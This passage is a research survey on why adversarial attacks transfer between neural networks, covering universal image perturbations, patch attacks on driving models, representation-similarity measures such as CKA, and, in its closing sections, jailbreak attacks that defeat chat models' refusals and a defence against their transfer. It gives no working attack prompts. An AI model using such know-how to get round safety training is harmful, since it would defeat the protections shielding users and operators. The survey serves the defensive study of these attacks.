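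These success rates do not show whether similar representations cause the transfer, and two of the study's results complicate that explanation. First, perturbations from a method designed for ordinary ImageNet classifiers did almost as well on the CLIP encoders as the best earlier ones designed for CLIP, averaging 50.8% and 51.6% respectively, so the attacker's networks and the targets need not share a training method. Second, as in the 2017 experiment, transfer was stronger in one direction than the other. Perturbations computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, while those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. A symmetric similarity score cannot explain this difference.

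The patterns may partly reflect the encoders' training data. Many contain shapes that resemble buildings and text, and these become clearer as more networks share a perturbation. Park and colleagues had similarly seen recognisable shapes emerge when more images shared one. The encoders, however, associate the patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese rather than with buildings. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that looked like such images.

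### Self-supervised encoders and driving models

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight networks with the same design, ResNet-50, trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which helps isolate the effect of the training method. One network learned from labels, and the other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for instance by giving two altered copies of a photograph similar representations. The universal attacks, described in the paper's supplementary material, include the 2017 algorithm and the singular vectors of Khrulkov and Oseledets.

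MoCoV3, the most robust self-supervised network, lost 38% of its accuracy on average across these attacks. The network trained with labels and SwAV, another self-supervised network, each lost 50%. Versions of the same method differed even more. In a separate comparison, MoCoV1 lost 77%, MoCoV2 39% and MoCoV3 36%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from MoCoV1 to MoCoV2 to extra layers that MoCoV2 places on top of the encoder during training. MoCoV2 also alters its training images more strongly, which they think matters less, but they had no pair of networks that differed in only one of these respects.

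The advantage of self-supervised training did not extend to every task. When the researchers kept the encoders fixed and built systems on top of them to label pixels or detect people, other attacks reduced performance by 73% to 85%, regardless of the encoder. The figures measure how vulnerable each encoder is, not whether one encoder's perturbation works on another. They do show that networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to universal perturbations.

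*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tested how well attacks transfer between three driving models in a simulator. The attacker placed a visible patch on a bus shelter or a billboard. The patch was meant to make the model advise driving on despite a pedestrian at a crosswalk, or turning towards a barrier on a highway. The study calculates the transfer rate by dividing a patch's success rate on another model by its success rate on the model it was made for. For example, a patch that succeeds 80% of the time on its original model and 64% of the time on another has a transfer rate of 80%. Transfer rates ranged from 73% to 91%.

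The study attributes transfer to a shared type of encoder, saying that Dolphins and LeapVAD both use CLIP. But its comparison of the systems lists LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL. OmniDrive, the supposedly more isolated model, was also almost as vulnerable to other models' patches as Dolphins was, with scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively. Three models are too few to separate the effect of the encoder from that of their other differences.

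### The convergence hypothesis

If capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, they might also come to share weaknesses. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such convergence is under way. They report, among other evidence, that as separately trained vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. They conjecture that images and text are different views of one underlying world, and that representations learned from either will approach a common model of it. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

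Testing the hypothesis requires comparing two sets of vectors that may have different numbers of dimensions and whose coordinates have no common meaning. The usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between items within each set instead of comparing the vectors directly.

Suppose that m images pass through two networks. Let X contain the first network's representations, with one row per image, and let Y contain the second network's. The matrices

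K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

hold the inner products between every two images, as each network represents them. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on training embeddings, gives the standard definition of CKA in two steps:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)², where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ).

The matrix H subtracts the average representation, so adding a constant to every vector has no effect. If the averages are already zero, tr(KHLH) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. Dividing by the square root puts the result between 0 and 1.

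The next table shows how three small networks might represent four images.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Network B is network A rotated by 90 degrees. Every pair of images has the same inner product in both networks, so their CKA is 1, even though each image's vector in B is perpendicular to its vector in A. Network C places image 1 opposite image 2, whereas network A places it opposite image 3. Multiplying the matching entries of the inner-product matrices for A and C and adding the results gives 4. The same calculation for each matrix with itself gives 8, so the CKA of A and C is 4/8 = 0.5. CKA therefore depends on how the images are arranged relative to one another but is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall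 scale.

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a simpler measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item, they found the k closest items in each model's space and computed the share that appeared on both lists. With k = 10, three neighbours in common give a score of 0.3.

### How much convergence is there?

The main criticism of the hypothesis is that similarity scores can rise without any real convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, CKA between unrelated representations is above zero, and this chance level grows roughly with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so their chance scores tend to be higher. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models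 with 12 and 32 layers have 384 pairs of layers, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above the average.

Their correction is to shuffle the items of one model, so that the image of a dog might be paired with the caption of a bridge, and repeat the whole analysis. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

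A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it, when they saw no systematic rise with size. For the overlap between neighbours, whose chance level here is only about 1%, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and describe this as refining the original hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is not only between local and global structure.

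Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbour result shows similarity in fine detail. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions that name the same make for a language model. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection. They interpret this as evidence that the models' representations match on broad categories but differ in the details within them.

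They also found that the trend towards better agreement flattens out for recent language models. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both groups agree that an image model and a text model are much less alike than two models of the same kind.

Adversarial images usually transfer from one vision model to another. Weak agreement between image and text representations does not settle whether vision models' representations are alike in enough detail for the models to share weaknesses. All of these scores also come from ordinary images and captions, and two networks that represent ordinary photographs similarly may still respond differently to a pattern that no photograph contains.

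### Does CKA predict transfer between image classifiers?

If similarity were reliably linked to transfer, the owner of a new network could estimate its exposure to transferred attacks by comparing it with public networks. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare image networks for this kind of estimate. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested the link directly on 20 convolutional classifiers, from AlexNet to large modern designs, with 14 combinations of attack and goal.

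CKA did not correlate consistently with transfer across networks for any attack they tested. They saw signs of a correlation for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but not for the ResNets or RegNets. A second score, which compared only layers at similar depths, did no better.

Part of the difficulty is that there was little variation to explain, since the average CKA for a pair of networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 and most attacks transferred more than 90% of the time. The variation in transfer depended on which network the attack came from and which it was used against, a distinction CKA ignores. Attacks computed on small networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best, and large networks were the easiest to fool with attacks from other networks. Average success against a network ranged from 68% for SqueezeNet to 87% for the largest RegNet.

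Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits, to estimate transfer from similarity and the number of layers in each network. They report an accuracy above 90% for two groups of attacks. However, nearly all of those attacks had average success rates between 92% and 94%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so guessing the average every time would have given a close estimate. The number of layers can identify the network, so the tree may have learned from that number alone that SqueezeNet is hard to fool.

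### The same function through different representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a reason why the similarity of two models' representations can fail to predict whether attacks transfer between them. They distinguish attacks on a model's input, such as altered pixels or extra words, from attacks on its internal representation, such as a vector added to the activations of a hidden layer. By this definition, X-Transfer attacks the input because it perturbs pixels, even though its loss compares embeddings. The vector that Gao and Oates added to BERT's token embeddings is an attack on a representation.

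The argument concerns two networks that always give the same output. The first computes a representation φ(x) with H dimensions and reads its score off with a weight vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The transformation cancels out, so f̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x) for every x, including adversarial inputs. The two networks are therefore vulnerable to exactly the same attacks on the input, as the rotated bottleneck networks were.

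Adding δ to the representation changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ = w · Qδ. These changes are equal only if Qδ happens to have the same component along w as δ.

Suppose the first network has φ(x) = (1, 3) and w = (2, 0), which gives a score of 2. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, so it has representation (3, 1), weights (0, 2) and the same score. Adding (−2, 0) to the first representation gives (−1, 3) and a score of −2, which changes the label. Adding the same vector to the second gives (1, 1), and the score is still 2. But an altered image that moves the first representation to (−1, 3) moves the second to (3, −1), and both scores become −2.

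Gupta and colleagues then ask what to expect if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of length ε on the first network is εw/‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = w · Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. Its average is zero and its variance is 1/H. The attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially with H:

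P( |R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −(H − 1)t² / 2 ).

With 512 dimensions, R is typically about 0.04 in size, and the chance that it reaches even 0.2 is below one in ten thousand.

Two representations that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1, because a rotation leaves all inner products unchanged, yet an attack on one can have almost no effect on the other. CKA can also be low when attacks do transfer, because the map Q between the representations may stretch the space as well as rotate it. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and we multiply one of them by 100 and divide its readout weight by 100. The network still computes the same function, so every attack on the input transfers, but the CKA between the two versions is only about 0.1.

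A trained network's internal representation can vary somewhat without changing its output. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the output the same. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), earlier work showed that the representations of models trained for prediction with a linear final layer are determined only up to an invertible linear map. This is consistent with the bottleneck result, because in those networks a different arrangement of features changed the function itself for unusual inputs, and with it the adversarial examples.

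### The test on image classifiers

To test the distinction, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 images of one class and computed universal perturbations meant to make a network assign them to another chosen class. They computed each perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks and tested it on others. For attacks on the input, they added the perturbation to the pixels. For attacks on the representation, they added it to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 and ran the remaining layers as usual.

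Both kinds of attack succeeded on the networks the attacker had used. On new networks, attacks on the input did about as well or slightly worse, while attacks on the representation rarely worked. Neither larger perturbations nor more source networks helped. The theory predicts that more source networks would not help, because knowing how seven networks happen to arrange their hidden units does not help predict how an eighth will arrange its own.

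Attacks on layer 1 were a partial exception and sometimes transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks have not diverged much by that layer. This agrees with Klause and Bunzel, who found the highest CKA in the first layers and linked it to the edges and textures that all image networks detect.

The high rate of targeted transfer for attacks on the input is surprising, because the targeted universal perturbations of Park and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues transferred poorly. The size of the perturbations may explain this. Gupta and colleagues used ℓ∞ limits from 0.25 to 1. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was more than six times that of the 2017 experiment, and the largest would have let the attacker replace the whole image. The attacker could then substitute an image of the target class, which would transfer because all ten networks can recognise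 it.

The researchers concede that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Their results on language models come closer to testing the role of geometry. Attacks on internal representations transferred between 13 variants of one model. The variants' representations of the same text pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9. The attacks mostly failed between models from different companies, where the cosine similarity was below 0.05, although CKA reached 0.99 for some of these pairs. A high CKA was therefore not enough for transfer, as the theory implies. The variants also had nearly identical weights, so the experiment does not show that similar directions alone would be enough.

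Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to models that join an image encoder to a language model. A component between the two converts images into vectors that the language model can process, and these vectors differed greatly between models. An image therefore resembles a change to the language model's internal representation more than it resembles text. This could explain why earlier researchers failed to transfer images that override safety training from one such model to another. The explanation is compatible with X-Transfer, because its perturbations only had to make captions and answers worse.

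### Does geometry predict robustness?

Representations might still reveal how easy a single network is to fool. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) studied this in 48 small networks that classified handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training, and the rest had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. The researchers measured how far an attack moved an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between image representations in the same network.

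When each network was tested against the attack it had been trained on, ranking the networks by accuracy gave the opposite order to ranking them by how little their representations moved. Networks trained on an attack with an ℓ∞ limit lost the least accuracy, but their representations moved the furthest. At the highest attack strength, only 30% of the attacked images still had their original among their ten nearest neighbours.

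The disagreement comes largely from unequal tests. The ℓ∞ attack in this study scales the gradient so that its largest entry meets the limit, which leaves most pixels almost unchanged. The sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full amount. At the same nominal size, the first attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and the second by 23.2. The table compares three kinds of network under the sign method at the highest strength.

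| Training | Accuracy lost | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Here the loss in accuracy and the movement of the representations follow the same order, but they are not proportional. Training on the ℓ∞ attack removed more than a quarter of the movement but less than a sixth of the loss in accuracy. Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Neither can replace the other, because a representation can move far without crossing a decision boundary, or cross one after moving only slightly.

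### Pushing representations apart

Safety-trained chat models refuse harmful requests, and attacks that overcome one model's refusals sometimes work on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that attacks transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Ball and colleagues (2025) linked an attack's success across different prompts to how far it shifts a model's activity along an internal direction associated with refusal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) proposed instead that successful attacks receive an unusually large share of the model's attention.

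*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of models' representations with how well attacks transferred between them. Within families of related models, similarity measured by CKA had a rank correlation of +0.91 with transfer success. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share slightly fewer attacks. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them. Related models have more in common than their representations, including training data and design, and any of these shared features could explain the positive correlation.

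A correlation cannot show whether similarity causes transfer, but an intervention might. Wertheizer and colleagues trained each of five models to represent harmful requests differently from another, fixed model by lowering its CKA with that model. For one pair, CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful requests but changed by only 0.01 on ordinary ones. The success rate of transferred attacks fell to 1.1% or less on all five models, and the largest drop was from 36%.

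One part of the training loss also moved the representations of harmful requests towards those that accompany a refusal, which should make a model safer whatever its similarity to others. Lowering CKA alone also reduced successful attacks to nearly zero, but at the strength needed for full protection it damaged the models' answers to ordinary requests. A model that produces garbled text can't give harmful help either, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

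Two further results suggest that the defence does more than break a shared geometry. In 21 of 25 tests, it reduced the success of attacks computed directly on the defended models, even though these attacks did not need to transfer. The most effective fixed models also came from other families, where greater similarity had been associated with less transfer. A more precise experiment would make a model less similar to one source of attacks without changing its similarity to a second source or its tendency to refuse. If geometry is the cause, only the attacks from the first source should stop working.
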